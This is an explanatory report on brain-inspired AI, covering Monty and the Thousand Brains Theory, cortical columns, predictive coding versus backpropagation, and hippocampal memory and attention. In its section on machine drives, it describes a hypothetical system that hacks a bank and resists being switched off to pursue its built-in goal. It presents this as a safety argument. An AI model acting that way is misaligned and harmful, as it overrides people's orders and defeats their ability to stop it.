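These are good results for sample efficiency, but Monty's designers gave it three-dimensional space, a measure of distance and the geometry of rotation, whereas the networks had to learn from flat images what happens when an object turns. The experiment shows how much built-in assumptions help when they suit the task. Building in such assumptions may be a fair model of the brain, if Zador and colleagues are right that animals inherit a useful starting point. But the experiment doesn't show which assumptions would help a machine learn law or chemistry.

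Leadholm and colleagues also tested continual learning by teaching the 77 objects one after another, without returning to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly as it learned more objects. The pre-trained network kept forgetting earlier objects, because training on each new object changed weights it needed to recognize the old ones.

Monty avoids this partly because it creates a separate model for each object, so learning about forks doesn't change its model of the mug. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty's memory is still small, with about 4 million stored numbers compared with the network's 86 million, and that an earlier model of this type resisted forgetting even with a fixed memory. A tougher comparison would have been a network with frozen weights that stored an example of each object and looked for the closest match, since it wouldn't have forgotten anything either.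 The skills that general AI most needs to keep learning may also be harder to separate than forks and mugs, because what a lawyer learns from one client often changes how they should deal with the next.

The largest difference was in computation, with Monty's training taking about 528 million times fewer calculations than the pre-trained network's. Nearly all of the network's calculations were in its earlier training, which covered more than 21,000 categories and which developers can reuse for other tasks, while Monty's training covered only 77 objects. The difference is a good reason to investigate this kind of learning for small robots, but it is weak evidence of how much computation a general system would need.

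### From household objects to general AI

Clay and colleagues want thousand-brains systems to use language, make long-term plans, understand abstract concepts and model other minds. They would leave some jobs, such as multiplying huge numbers or predicting protein structures, to other technologies. The 2025 experiments tested none of the goals. They also left out objects that move or change shape, objects made of other objects, learning without labels, and any action that changes the world.

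Progress since then has been similarly modest. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* review (2026) reported a working prototype in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that the virtual rat and fly use, a prototype sensor module for two dimensions, and better modelling of objects made of parts. The project has also tried Monty outside the simulator, and its *2025/12* history (2025) includes a robot hackathon and work on ultrasound.

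By scaling, Clay and her colleagues mostly mean adding modules. All modules exchange messages in one standard format, so an engineer can connect more of them, or combine touch with vision, without redesigning the system. But the time Monty takes to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. With 77,000 objects, it would need roughly a thousand times as much calculation as with 77. Leadholm and colleagues hope to fix this with learning rules that merge similar models and reuse shared parts, so that Monty could store one handle for many mugs. They have not yet demonstrated these rules at scale.

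Abstract thought is a bigger problem. The theory holds that the brain stores all knowledge in reference frames, including knowledge of mathematics and society. It is obvious what a location on a mug is and what it means to move from one to another, but not what either would mean for a legal argument or a business plan. The uniformity of the cortex gives engineers a reason to hope that one mechanism can do everything, but they won't have that mechanism until somebody discovers the coordinates for abstract subjects or designs a module that can discover them.

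Another objection is that hand-designed parts may limit Monty. For decades, computer-vision engineers designed detectors for edges and shapes by hand, but in the 2010s networks that learned features from large datasets outperformed those detectors. Monty's designers likewise chose its coordinates, its measures of curvature and its rule that shape matters more than colour. Clay and colleagues used simple, explicit parts so that they could see what the system was doing, and they expect to replace some of them with neural components that are more powerful but harder to understand. This could remove the limit on Monty's abilities, but it would also remove a safety advantage, because researchers can currently inspect Monty's model of an object such as a mug.

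### Is the column a real unit?

Anatomists have a different complaint, that researchers use the word "column" for structures of very different sizes. Haueis and Margulies describe the central purpose of the column concept as identifying the building block of the cortex, a distinct module that performs the same computation everywhere, but it is unclear which of these structures a machine should copy. Da Costa and Martin (2010) point out that in a cat, a column of cells that favour one eye is about half a millimetre across, while a column of cells that favour lines at one angle is about a tenth of a millimetre.

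In *The cortical column*, Horton and Adams (2005) reviewed fifty years of research and came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". They had found conflicting evidence and puzzling differences between species. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* notes, for example, that tree shrews have no eye-preference columns and that in squirrel monkeys the columns vary between animals and even within one animal. If these columns were essential to vision, evolution would probably have kept them more consistent. In a passage that appears in *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections*, Purves and colleagues suggested that the patterns are just a side effect of how neurons form connections.

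Other neuroscientists still defend the column. *Columnar connectome* cites a large body of research, much of it on vision in monkeys, in which tens of thousands of neurons in a column share a preference for a stimulus and respond together. This is good evidence that columns exist in some areas, but much weaker evidence for the Thousand Brains Theory, because neurons can share a preference for vertical lines without containing a model of an object such as a cup.

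The cortex could still be uniform even if it isn't made of columns. Some critics would replace the column with a "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections that recurs throughout the cortex without clear boundaries between copies. Engineers could still hope to find a single learning procedure in such a pattern, and Flourish, another research effort, is looking for one. But they could no longer cite the brain as proof that intelligence comes from thousands of self-contained modules. They would have to justify Monty's design by its results, which so far cover only household objects.

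### Would a machine cortex have dangerous drives?

Hawkins accepts that his research could lead to general AI, but he doesn't think such an AI would be dangerous. He distinguishes the neocortex from the "old brain" beneath it, which produces hunger, fear, greed and the urge to survive. The neocortex learns a model of the world, which he compares to a map. A map can help someone reach a hospital or rob a bank, but it has no goals of its own. He therefore expects a machine that copies only the neocortex to be intelligent without having dangerous drives.

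He also thinks a machine could pursue a harmful goal out of control only if two unlikely things happened. It would have to accept its first instruction and ignore every later one, and it would have to control enough of the world's resources that nobody could stop it. Engineers could also build in safeguards, as they do with cars that brake automatically for obstacles.

Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, agrees with much of this, including that a cortex alone would have no goals. He drew partly on Hawkins in dividing the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, and he admires Hawkins for thinking about where the research might lead. But, he writes, "A cortex by itself was never the plan!" Hawkins imagines robots building on Mars, and says that nobody would want them to lie around in the sun all day. To get them to build, someone has to give them a substitute for the old brain,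 and the safety of the machine depends on what that substitute rewards.

Byrnes sorts the possible drives into three groups. The first group is probably necessary for intelligence and includes curiosity and perhaps an urge to pay attention to people and language. He thinks these drives may be fairly easy to build. The second group, which includes sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness, makes people behave well but doesn't seem necessary for intelligence. He notes that some sociopaths are highly capable even though they lack many of these feelings. The third group contains drives that no animal has ever had, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

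He expects developers to build in curiosity and add whatever drive suits their business. Nobody knows how the brain produces sympathy, and developers can make a working system without it. The bank-balance drive would even work well at first, while the system was capable only of honest work. Once it became more capable, it might discover that hacking the bank was faster, and that it could earn more if nobody could switch it off. This also weakens Hawkins's point about ignored instructions. A system without any special flaw can ignore a later order if obeying it would mean less of what the system was built to pursue. Automatic braking works because engineers can specify what an obstacle is, but nobody can yet specify harm that way.

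Hawkins could answer that people should use a machine cortex only as a map, asking it questions and doing everything else themselves. This would be safer, but every company that has the technology would have to turn down the profits from machines that act on their own. It might also make the machine less intelligent, because solving a hard problem involves deciding which idea to pursue and when to give up, and those decisions require some standard of better and worse.

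Monty builds its models without any reward, which supports, on a small scale, Hawkins's claim that knowledge and motives can be separate. But the models alone don't determine where the sensor goes next, so the designers wrote rules for that, such as following an edge or moving to wherever will best resolve an uncertainty. These rules are harmless because Monty can only look at things. Leadholm and colleagues want later versions to act on the world. The uses they suggest, which include pest control, maintenance of renewable-energy equipment and medical ultrasound, would each need their own goals.

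If Monty ever became powerful, the Thousand Brains Project might not be the one to choose its goals, because anyone who downloaded the code could set them. The code has been free to use since November 2024, including in commercial products, and Numenta has promised not to enforce its patents on the approach.

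## How the cortex might learn without backpropagation

Monty learns a new mug by storing each point its sensor visits, so it never has to work out which of many connections caused a mistake, but the cortex probably does. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) gives the example of a child learning which sounds go with which letters. After a parent corrects her, connections have to change in the areas for hearing, vision and linking the two. Changing the wrong ones could damage what she already knows. Deciding which connections to change, and by how much, is called the credit-assignment problem.

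A learning rule is a procedure for solving this problem. Discovering the cortex's rule would speed up AI development only if the rule were better than backpropagation in some way.

### What backpropagation requires

Backpropagation starts with the error at the output and works out how much each neuron in each earlier layer contributed to it. For layer $l$, the calculation is:

$$\delta_l = W_{l+1}^{\top}\left(f'(W_{l+1}h_l)\odot\delta_{l+1}\right)$$

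Here $h_l$ is the activity of the neurons in layer $l$, and $W_{l+1}$ is the set of weights that carry it to the next layer. For each neuron in the next layer, the error signal $\delta_{l+1}$ gives how much the final error would grow if that neuron were slightly more active. The function $f$ turns a neuron's total input into its activity, its slope $f'$ measures how sensitive the neuron currently is, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists neuron by neuron. The symbol $\top$ means that the error travels backward through the same weights. The software repeats this calculation layer by layer back to the input, then changes the weights.

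Soon after backpropagation became popular in the 1980s, neuroscientists objected that a brain could not do it. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) reviews the main objections. One, known as the weight transport problem, is that backpropagation uses the same weights in reverse, but real connections carry signals only one way. The brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that continued to match the first set as the brain learned.

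Another objection is that backpropagation's error signals don't affect the neurons' activity as they pass through the network, whereas feedback in the brain does. Backpropagation also has separate phases, because the network has to finish its forward calculation and hold the results while the errors travel back. Bartunov and colleagues knew of no straightforward evidence for such phases in the brain.

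### Predictive coding

The main rival is predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999 as a theory of the visual cortex. In their version, each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below it. Whittington and Bogacz later reversed the predictions so that they run from input to output, as in an ordinary neural network. Most of the AI experiments use this reversed version, so their results are only indirect evidence about the cortex.

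A predictive-coding network has an "energy", which is half the sum of all its squared prediction errors:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{l}\lVert h_l - f(W_l h_{l-1})\rVert^2$$

Each term compares a layer's actual activity with what the previous layer predicts. To learn from an example, the network fixes its input neurons to the example and its output neurons to the correct answer. The neurons in between then adjust their activity, step by step, until the energy stops falling. Only after this settling do the weights change, in the direction that lowers the energy further:

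$$\Delta h = -\gamma\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \Delta W = -\alpha\frac{\partial E}{\partial W}$$

The numbers $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the step sizes. Both changes are local, because each neuron needs only its own error and those of its neighbours, and each connection needs only the activity at one end and the error at the other.

For example, suppose three neurons form a chain, both connections have a weight of 1, and each neuron passes on its weighted input. An input of 1 gives the middle neuron an activity of 1 and produces an output of 1, but the correct output is 3.

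The network fixes the input at 1 and the output at 3. The middle neuron's activity starts at 1, which matches the input's prediction but predicts an output that is too low by 2, so the energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0^2 + 2^2) = 2$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the activity rises to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and approaches 2. At 2, the middle neuron's activity is 1 higher than the input predicts, and the output is 1 higher than the middle neuron predicts. Settling has divided one error of 2 into two errors of 1 and reduced the energy to 1.

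Each weight now changes by $\alpha$ times the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first weight grows by $0.1 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.1$ and the second by $0.1 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.2$. The next time the network receives an input of 1, it will produce $1.1 \times 1.2 = 1.32$. Backpropagation with the same $\alpha$ would add 0.2 to both weights and produce 1.44, which is closer to 3. Predictive coding could get equally close with a larger $\alpha$, so the more interesting difference is how the two rules divide the change between the weights.

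Predictive coding still faces some biological objections, including that it needs backward weights that match the forward ones. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, reply that if the weights start out matched, they will stay matched, because the rule changes both by the same amount. If they start out different, a gradual decay of all connections could erase the difference. The network's activity also takes time to settle, and Bartunov and colleagues doubted that a brain could wait for this while acting in real time. Song and colleagues assume that settling is fast, but note that the network can also learn while its activity is still changing.

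### Settling first and learning second

Song and colleagues argue that the settling improves learning. They call the principle "prospective configuration" because the neurons first take on the activity they should have after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity permanent. Engineers had usually treated the settling as a drawback of making backpropagation look more biological.

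They give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, because it has hurt its ear. Next time, it should expect less sound but just as much smell. But both expectations depend on the same neurons. Backpropagation weakens the shared connections, so the bear also expects a weaker smell of salmon.

For example, suppose we add a second output to the three-neuron chain and set all three weights to 1, so that the sight of the river predicts a sound of 1 and a smell of 1. The correct values are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. During settling, the middle neuron falls from 1 to two-thirds. The predicted smell is now too low, so predictive coding strengthens the connection to smell, which partly makes up for the weaker shared connection. Backpropagation doesn't change the connection to smell, because the predicted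 smell was correct at the start. The table shows the result of one weight change, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 for backpropagation and 0.25 for predictive coding so that both correct the sound equally.

| Expectation | Before | Correct value | After backpropagation | After predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of water | 1.00 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Smell of salmon | 1.00 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Predictive coding damages the prediction of the smell about a third as much as backpropagation does. Backpropagation would repair the damage over further rounds of training, but an animal may have to act before then.

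Song and colleagues measured this interference in larger networks by comparing the direction in which the outputs moved with the direction of the correct answer. With backpropagation, the two directions differed more as networks got deeper, because changes in one layer interfered with changes in another. Prospective configuration kept them much closer together. In a 15-layer network that classified images, it also reduced test error faster than backpropagation did.

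The researchers then compared the rules on problems like those an animal faces. The networks had to learn from one example at a time, from few examples, or while the researchers kept changing which output stood for which category. In another test, the networks alternated between two tasks, each involving five kinds of clothing from a standard set of small pictures. Prospective configuration forgot less of one task while learning the other, and relearned faster. It also did better on small colour photographs and on three classic reinforcement-learning tasks. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each rule, which makes the comparison fairer.

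Some of the evidence for prospective configuration comes from an earlier experiment in which people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. The force pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. When participants later met the "blue" force on a red background, they also changed how they moved on blue backgrounds, without having just seen one. A small predictive-coding network reproduced this. The force reactivated the hidden neuron that represented the blue situation, so that neuron's connections changed, whereas in a network trained by backpropagation the neuron stayed inactive and its connections did not change. This makes prospective configuration a plausible account of how people learn, but other researchers had already explained the same behaviour with more abstract models of how people infer their situation.

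The results for AI are promising but limited. Song and colleagues mainly counted how many examples a network needed, but prospective configuration does much more calculation per example. Its advantage was also greatest when the weights changed after every example. Developers usually average over a batch of examples before changing the weights, which smooths out backpropagation's erratic changes and reduces the advantage. Batches are easy to arrange when training a language model, but an AI system that kept learning while in use would often have to learn from single events, and the advantage could matter more there.

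### Random feedback and dendrites

Other researchers have tried to keep backpropagation's error signals while making them more biologically plausible. In feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random weights, and under some conditions the forward weights adjust until this feedback becomes useful. The backward weights don't have to match the forward ones, though *Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks* cites a finding that it helps if they have the same signs. Other theories rely on dendrites, which could let a neuron keep an error signal apart from its ordinary input and so learn without separate phases. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, the model neurons have several compartments and learn continuously. They learn much as they would with backpropagation when the feedback strength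 is set low, while a high setting pulls their activity towards a target. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) describes neurons that anticipate their own near-future activity, and backward connections that learn suitable strengths instead of copying those of the forward connections. These models answer several of the biological objections to backpropagation, but engineers whose chips already run it don't face those problems.

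### From failure on ImageNet to deeper networks

A learning rule that works on small problems may fail on large ones. Bartunov and colleagues tested several brain-inspired rules on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The rules included feedback alignment and versions of target propagation, in which each layer receives a target for its activity instead of an error. On handwritten digits and small photographs, some rules were nearly as accurate as backpropagation. On ImageNet, feedback alignment misclassified 93% of the test images and target propagation at least 98%, compared with 71% for backpropagation in a network of the same design.

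Even backpropagation did badly, because the researchers didn't let neurons share identical weights, a standard technique that they considered impossible in a brain. They also warned that the other learning rules might do better with better tuning. They didn't test predictive coding, but their results made it hard to assume that a biologically plausible rule would scale.

Predictive coding also performed worse in networks deeper than about seven layers, because most of the error stayed near the output and the early layers had almost nothing to learn from. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) identified two causes. Activity could fade away or explode as it moved forward through the layers, and deeper networks took longer to settle. They fixed only the first problem, by rescaling each layer, but this was enough to train networks of up to 128 layers on simple images of digits and clothes.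 Much shallower networks can handle those images, so the experiment is evidence that deep predictive-coding networks can be stable, but not yet that the extra layers are useful.

Other groups moved to harder images. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 15 hidden layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories, and they performed nearly as well as networks trained with backpropagation. *Error Highways* (2026) reports successfully training very deep networks by keeping the error signal from fading.

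*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reports the first predictive-coding network trained on full-size ImageNet. The ten-layer network's top five predictions missed the correct category for 13.23% of test images, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained by backpropagation. This is a large advance on the 2018 results, though part of it comes from allowing the shared weights that Bartunov and colleagues had ruled out. The error rate is only slightly better than the 15.3% achieved by AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012.

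Instead of stacking layers, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, joined the ends of a shallow network to form a loop. Activity could go round the loop many times, while the error had to cross at most four layers. One version needed more rounds for Sudoku puzzles that required longer chains of deduction.

They also used predictive coding to train a looped version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had 8.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), whereas leading language models have many billions, and it learned from 48 million tokens, or pieces of text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 110.8, compared with 112.6 when they trained the same network with exact gradients, the kind of error information backpropagation provides. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the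 next token, so lower is better. Predictive coding did better in all three runs, but the gap is small, and neither model would be of any practical use as a language model.

### Copying backpropagation to catch up with it

Progress since 2018 has come partly from making predictive coding more like backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues nudge the output slightly, once towards the correct answer and once away from it, instead of fixing it to the correct answer, and then compare the two settled states. As the nudge gets smaller, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. But a small nudge keeps the neurons' activity from changing much before the weights do, and Song and colleagues believe prospective configuration is better because of this change in activity.

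Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, make a similar trade. Each layer in their networks keeps a running total of its past errors, which helps the error signal reach distant layers. In networks of simplified, linear neurons, the settled totals provide exactly the information that backpropagation would. On images of clothes, their method matched backpropagation in networks of up to 128 layers, including deep, narrow networks where ordinary predictive coding fell behind. They acknowledge that the method loses the benefits of prospective configuration when it settles fully, and suggest letting the totals decay gradually to recover some of those benefits.

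Predictive coding outperformed backpropagation on small problems when it behaved differently from backpropagation. On larger problems, it has mostly kept up by behaving like backpropagation, and nobody in this research has yet shown that the version that behaves differently keeps its advantage at scale.

### Is it better for the same amount of computation?

No brain-derived rule has clearly beaten backpropagation on a large task with the same amount of computation. In Kerjan and colleagues' experiment, backpropagation took 36 hours on one chip, while their best method took 18 days for a slightly worse result. A version that needs less computation took 10 days and had an error rate of 14.02%. They expect better software to speed up their method, but the 18-day version would have to run 12 times as fast to match backpropagation's speed.

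Salvatori and Forasassi's language result doesn't settle the question either. Their method used 400 steps of an extra calculation to find the nudged state before each weight change on the Wikipedia text. Seely and Gould's method uses twice as many settling steps as there are layers, so a 128-layer network needs 256 before each weight change, whereas backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass.

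Song and colleagues point to a faster variant of predictive coding that changes the weights after every settling step and takes about as long as backpropagation. However, when Salvatori and Forasassi compared several variants on a five-layer network, this one had the lowest accuracy on all three image datasets. With further modifications, it did much better in a larger network.

Special hardware could change the comparison. In an analogue circuit, settling could happen physically, as when connected springs come to rest, instead of through millions of calculated steps. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (Oh, 2026) proposes a digital chip with a separate core for every neuron. Updating a layer of $n$ neurons would take time proportional to $n$, compared with $n^2$ if the connections were handled one after another. That is a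 theoretical advantage over serial processing, but the chips developers use for backpropagation already process huge numbers of connections at once. Kerjan and colleagues at the company Rain AI, who are interested in analogue computing, say it is unclear whether predictive-coding networks would run efficiently on analogue hardware.

### What a better rule would do to AI progress

A clearly better learning rule would carry a high capability risk. If it needed fewer examples, developers could train stronger models on the data they already have, and do better in fields where data is scarce. If it could learn from single events without damaging older knowledge, it would help with long projects. If it ran on ordinary chips, companies could try it on their existing networks within weeks. A rule that needed analogue hardware would take longer to spread, because someone would first have to design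 and make the chips, but it could eventually make training much cheaper.

There are good reasons to expect less than this. In *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) proved that predictive coding converges to critical points of the error function that backpropagation minimises, where a tiny change to the weights makes almost no difference to the error. They conclude that predictive coding can in theory do as well as backpropagation, but the result also suggests that the finished network may be no better. Because a network has many such points, one learning rule could still reach a good one with fewer examples than the other.

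The brain's efficiency may also come from something other than its learning rule, such as the inherited starting point that Zador and colleagues stress. Bartunov and colleagues raise the possibility that people do well on hard tasks because of other adaptive abilities. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, the learning rule must account for more of the brain's efficiency, and discovering it would be more valuable.

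It matters to a neuroscientist whether a finding confirms a known rule or reveals a new one. Predictive coding has been public for decades, and several groups have released code for it. Strong evidence that the cortex uses it would be important for neuroscience and might attract more engineers, but it wouldn't give them a new algorithm. A recording that revealed an unknown rule would be riskier, especially if the rule beat well-tuned backpropagation in simulations using the same amount of computation, by a margin that grew with network size. Song and colleagues found that their rule's advantage grew with network depth, but they measured it per example and on small images. Repeating the comparison on a language model with equal computation would show whether their rule is a serious concern.

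## Hippocampal memory and learning after deployment

A better learning rule might let an AI system learn from single events, but brains may be able to do this largely because they have two memory systems. One stores an event almost immediately, and the other learns slowly from many events. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out this theory in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. Fellous and colleagues think the theory could help solve a basic problem in continual learning: a network that changes easily also forgets easily.

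### Two memory systems

The theory starts from people with damage to the hippocampus and the areas around it. In the 1950s, surgeons removed large parts of this system from both sides of a patient's brain. The patient, known as HM, could not remember new events and had lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, but his intelligence and older memories seemed intact. Patients like HM can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure they see in a mirror, but they have great difficulty learning an arbitrary pair of words.

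In some severe cases, the memory loss reaches back 15 years or more, with the oldest memories surviving best. This suggests that a memory depends on the hippocampus at first and gradually becomes independent of it. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampal system was damaged within 24 hours of an experience performed no better than chance when tested on it, while rats damaged later did much better, so something had strengthened the memory elsewhere in the meantime. These results count against the simpler explanation that the brain makes two copies at the start and the hippocampal copy fades faster. If that were true, an animal with a damaged hippocampus would never remember an old experience better than a recent one.

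McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus receives a compressed version of the cortex's activity during an experience and stores it in a small set of neurons. Each of these neurons responds to a particular combination of sights, sounds and other elements. Because so few neurons take part, two similar experiences can activate quite different sets. The connections between the active neurons strengthen, so reactivating some of them can later reactivate the rest.

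The hippocampus then sends the completed pattern back to the cortex. This happens when something reminds a person of the experience. It also happens during rest and sleep, when neuroscientists call it replay. Each replay slightly changes the cortex's connections, until the cortex can reproduce the memory without the hippocampus.

Recordings from rats support part of this. Hippocampal neurons that fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it later rested or slept somewhere else, but not when it slept before exploring. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that replay also restored patterns in the cortex.

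### Why the cortex learns slowly

McClelland and colleagues use findings from artificial neural networks to explain why memories that end up in the cortex are not stored there immediately. In one experiment, people memorised a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive–dishtowel", and then a second list that gave the same first words new partners. By the time they had learned the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. When other researchers trained a network on similar lists, it lost virtually the whole first list before it got a single pair from the second list right. Researchers call this kind of forgetting catastrophic interference.

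McClelland and colleagues looked for the same problem in a network that had learned general facts about plants and animals. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they repeated only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as flightless swimmers. This slightly improved its answers about fish but made its answers about other birds much worse. When they mixed the penguin facts with all the earlier ones, the network learned about penguins more slowly but forgot almost nothing.

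On this theory, the hippocampus stores the memory of the penguin while the cortex slowly integrates it with everything else it has learned. Replay repeats the memory with other experiences in between, so the cortex doesn't learn about penguins in isolation.

Engineers can also prevent interference by giving each memory its own units, but this limits the network's ability to generalize. A network can infer that a sparrow has wings because it represents sparrows much as it represents robins. If the two representations had nothing in common, learning about one bird would not help the network learn about the other. Monty's separate object models involve the same trade-off.

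### Did engineers get replay from the brain?

Experience replay in DeepMind's Atari agent is a popular example of an idea that moved from neuroscience to AI. In 2015, DeepMind described how the agent learned dozens of video games from the screen images and the score. It stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them. Successive moments in a game look much alike, and training a network on a run of similar examples can overwrite what it learned earlier. DeepMind called the method biologically inspired.

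However, Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay in machine learning in 1992, three years before the theory of complementary learning systems appeared. McClelland and colleagues credit the neuroscientist David Marr with proposing the idea of replay even earlier, in 1971. Neuroscience could therefore have influenced the method, but the dates don't show that it did. An engineer could also have invented it just to get more use out of each experience.

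The 1995 explanation of why mixing old and new experiences helps learning came largely from experiments on artificial networks. Neuroscience gave researchers a reason to take replay seriously, but AI already had a working version. DeepMind's engineers could have found the method in the AI literature without knowing anything about the hippocampus, so neuroscience probably did very little to speed up the development of the Atari agent.

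### Attention as a memory

A computer can store old experiences exactly, so the harder problem for engineers is retrieving the right one from a partial cue. Transformers do this with attention, a calculation that works almost exactly like a model of associative memory.

The model began with John Hopfield's networks of 1982, which store patterns in the connections between neurons and can restore a whole pattern from a fragment. Their capacity is small. A network that stores patterns of $d$ numbers can hold only about $0.138d$ random patterns, even if it is allowed small errors. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version with a much larger capacity. It starts with a cue $\xi$, compares it with every stored pattern $x_i$, and replaces it with a weighted average of the patterns:

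$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot\xi}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_j\cdot\xi}}$$

The product $x_i\cdot\xi$ multiplies the two patterns number by number and adds the results, so it is large when they agree. The second formula, softmax, turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the network favours the best match.

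For example, suppose someone saw an object in each of three places, and a network stores each place and its object as a pattern of four numbers. The first two numbers stand for the place and the last two for the object. The cue is the kitchen with no object, or $(1, 1, 0, 0)$.

| Memory | Stored pattern | Match with cue | Weight if β = 2 | Weight if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in the kitchen | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
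| Book in the study | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Spade in the garden | (−1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

With $\beta = 2$, the network fills in the missing object and returns $(0.96, 0.96, 0.93, -0.96)$, which is very close to the keys. With $\beta = 0.5$, it returns $(0.58, 0.58, 0.15, -0.58)$, a blurred mixture in which the third number is close to zero.

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with $d$. If a pattern is different enough from the others, the network retrieves it in a single step. If several patterns are very similar, it may return their average.

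They also showed that this update is the same calculation as a transformer's attention:

$$\text{attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A language model turns each token of its input into a query, a key and a value. The queries in $Q$ act as cues, which the model compares with stored patterns, the keys in $K$. The resulting weights determine how much of each value in $V$ the model retrieves. Each key contains $d_k$ numbers, and $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ corresponds to $\beta$. It would be 0.5 for the four-number patterns above, but a transformer can still learn to retrieve sharply by making its queries and keys larger.

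Separating keys from values lets a system use one kind of information to find a memory and another to represent its content. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) compare this to a book, whose index helps a reader find a page but doesn't contain the page's text. They suggest that the brain divides memory in a similar way, with keys in and around the hippocampus and values in the cortex.

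*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also compares the transformer with the hippocampus and its neighbouring areas in function, though not in anatomy, because both connect separate elements and retrieve them from partial cues. The comparison fits the theory of complementary learning systems well, since a language model can use a new fact in its prompt immediately, without changing its weights, while the weights learn slowly from a huge number of examples. But the model loses the contents of its prompt when the session ends. It has rough counterparts to the brain's fast and slow memories, but no replay to carry knowledge from one to the other.

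### Transformers and the brain's maps

The link between transformers and the hippocampus also holds for a detailed model of navigation. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which neuroscientists designed to explain recordings from the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, learns to predict what it will encounter next as it moves. Suppose it encounters a cat, then a dog after moving north, a frog after moving east, and a pig after moving south. If it now moves west, it should predict the cat, even though it has never moved west from the pig. To do this, it needs to have learned from other environments that these four moves lead back to the start.

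The machine keeps a running code for its location, which it updates after every move. It stores each sight together with the location code, and can later use either one to retrieve the other. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) simplified this retrieval to a single step and compared it with attention:

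$$\underbrace{\alpha\,(g_t G^{\top})\,X}_{\text{hippocampal model}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t G^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)X}_{\text{transformer}}$$

Here $g_t$ is the code for the present location, $G$ holds the codes for earlier locations, $X$ holds the sensory input received there, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Apart from scaling, the only difference is the softmax. The location code acts as a transformer's position encoding, which marks where each token comes in the text. Position encodings are often fixed in advance, but here the network learns how each move should change the code.

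Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer with learned location codes. Some of its units developed regular activity patterns like those of grid cells, the neurons that inspired Monty's coordinate systems. The transformer also learned from far fewer examples than the original hippocampal model. They caution that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because they hadn't optimised the original model's code and had stopped its training early.

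In this case, AI helped neuroscience more than neuroscience helped AI. Neuroscientists gained a better model of the hippocampus, while AI developers gained some evidence that learned position encodings can help a model apply the structure of one environment to another. Whittington and colleagues say that engineers developed the transformer "without the brain in mind", which is hard to reconcile with the workshop paper's claim that attention draws on a principle of the cortex.

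### A scaffold for memories

More recently, Chandra, Sharma and colleagues did propose a new design based on the hippocampus. Their paper, *Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus* (2025), describes a simulated circuit called Vector-HaSH. They designed it to avoid the "memory cliff" of Hopfield networks, which lose even their old memories once they have stored too many patterns, whereas human memories usually fade more gradually. They also found a cliff in several improved versions of these networks, including modern Hopfield networks.

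Vector-HaSH separates a memory's address from its content. The addresses come from grid cells, which are grouped into modules. Each module has a limited number of states, but ten modules with 100 states each would have $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, combinations. The circuit could make all of them stable with about a thousand neurons.

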